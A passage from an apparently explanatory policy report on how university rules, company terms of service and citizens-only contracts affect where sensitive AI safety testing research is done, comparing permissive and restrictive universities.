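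### Legal risk to outside testers

The biologists who write the 500 questions must ask AI models to answer them. If they download a model, the company that made it cannot cut off their access. If they use a commercial chatbot, the company could mistake hundreds of questions about dangerous viruses for attempted misuse. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites research showing that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so testers who find a flaw risk losing access or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a "safe harbor" for independent testing, similar to the protection that computer security researchers already have.

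Companies may rarely carry out the threats in their terms of service. Nonprofits face this risk too, so it does not explain why they would do this work more readily than universities. But it may deter individual professors and students more, since a nonprofit whose main work is testing models can negotiate permission once and rely on it for several projects.

A professor can remove the legal risk by signing an agreement with the company, but the company will usually want to read the paper before it is published. The biologists might therefore begin with an unrestricted project and end up with a contract much like the one for the unreleased model. University rules matter indirectly, by limiting the terms a professor can accept in exchange for legal protection.

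### The citizens-only contract

University rules are the main obstacle to the cyber test, which has a willing sponsor, needs no clearance and could be run on open-weight models. Universities have seen similar contracts since at least the early 2000s, when *Restrictions on Research Awards*, by an AAU/COGR task force led by Julie Norris of MIT, described a significant increase over three years in awards that limited publication or required approval before foreign nationals could take part.

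Repealing the rules would allow the test but would not make it easy to staff. At least 26 percent of newly hired assistant professors in CRA's survey were nonresidents, and departments did not know the status of another 20 percent. CRA counts permanent residents together with citizens, so a citizens-only project would exclude still more people. The university would also lose the export control exemption for the project. The growth in Minnesota's restricted projects since 2020 suggests that some professors would accept these drawbacks.

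### Universities that permit restricted work and universities that refuse it

If university rules drove sensitive AI safety research off campus, universities that permit restricted work should have more of that research than those that refuse it. Comparing the two groups is the nearest thing to a natural experiment, but it has to rely on indirect evidence because nobody appears to publish a count of such projects by university.

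The rules seem to make little difference to hazardous research that has no outside restrictions, since researchers from several of the universities with the strictest rules helped write the WMDP benchmark. Stanford's strict rule has not kept it out of open AI research. The university ranked fifth among all organizations in Hao and colleagues' count of foundation model papers, behind Google, Microsoft, Tsinghua University and Meta.

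Ordinary departments do little research with outside restrictions, even where the rules allow it. Michigan received few requests and Indiana none, while Illinois, which had more projects, had also built a dedicated facility. The government's public accounts of its AI tests name no department at a strict or a permissive university as a partner. Agencies may not list everyone they work with, so this is only modest evidence that the rules are not decisive.

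Most of the classified research that universities manage is done in attached laboratories, such as the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins, which does $480 million of it a year. Johns Hopkins bars such research from its academic campuses, and Scott Zeger, its vice provost for research, called the laboratory "a separate entity from the academic part of the university" in The Dartmouth's *Grants limited to publishable work* (2009). Johns Hopkins is therefore restrictive judged by its departments alone, but among the most permissive universities in the country when its laboratory is included.

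Carnegie Mellon has the same division on a smaller scale. Mingyan Liu proposed that the university's Software Engineering Institute help assess AI models, which suggests that the institute has suitable facilities, but the proposal was for future work. The $480 million at Johns Hopkins covers every classified subject, so it does not measure the laboratory's work on AI safety either.

The comparison also cannot show whether the permissive rules or the secret work came first. Carnegie Mellon and MIT both wrote their rules to fit laboratories they already had. A university with a large defense laboratory will have both a permissive clause and a lot of secret work, even if the clause did not cause the work.

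Refusals are hard to count as well. Wybourne, a Dartmouth official, told the student newspaper in 2009 that professors "know about it and won't apply" for certain restricted grants because of the college's policy. A strict rule can therefore deter many projects without officials turning any down. Some of these professors may also do secret work as consultants to a company or a national laboratory, and universities don't count that work.

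Better evidence could come from records that some universities already keep. Carnegie Mellon's yearly list of restricted contracts, for example, gives each contract's title, sponsor, investigators and funding. If several universities with different rules marked the AI projects on such lists and included the requests they had refused, researchers could compare the universities. A university that changes its rule, as Minnesota did in 2025, could also compare its lists from before and after the change. The lists would still leave out professors who never applied.
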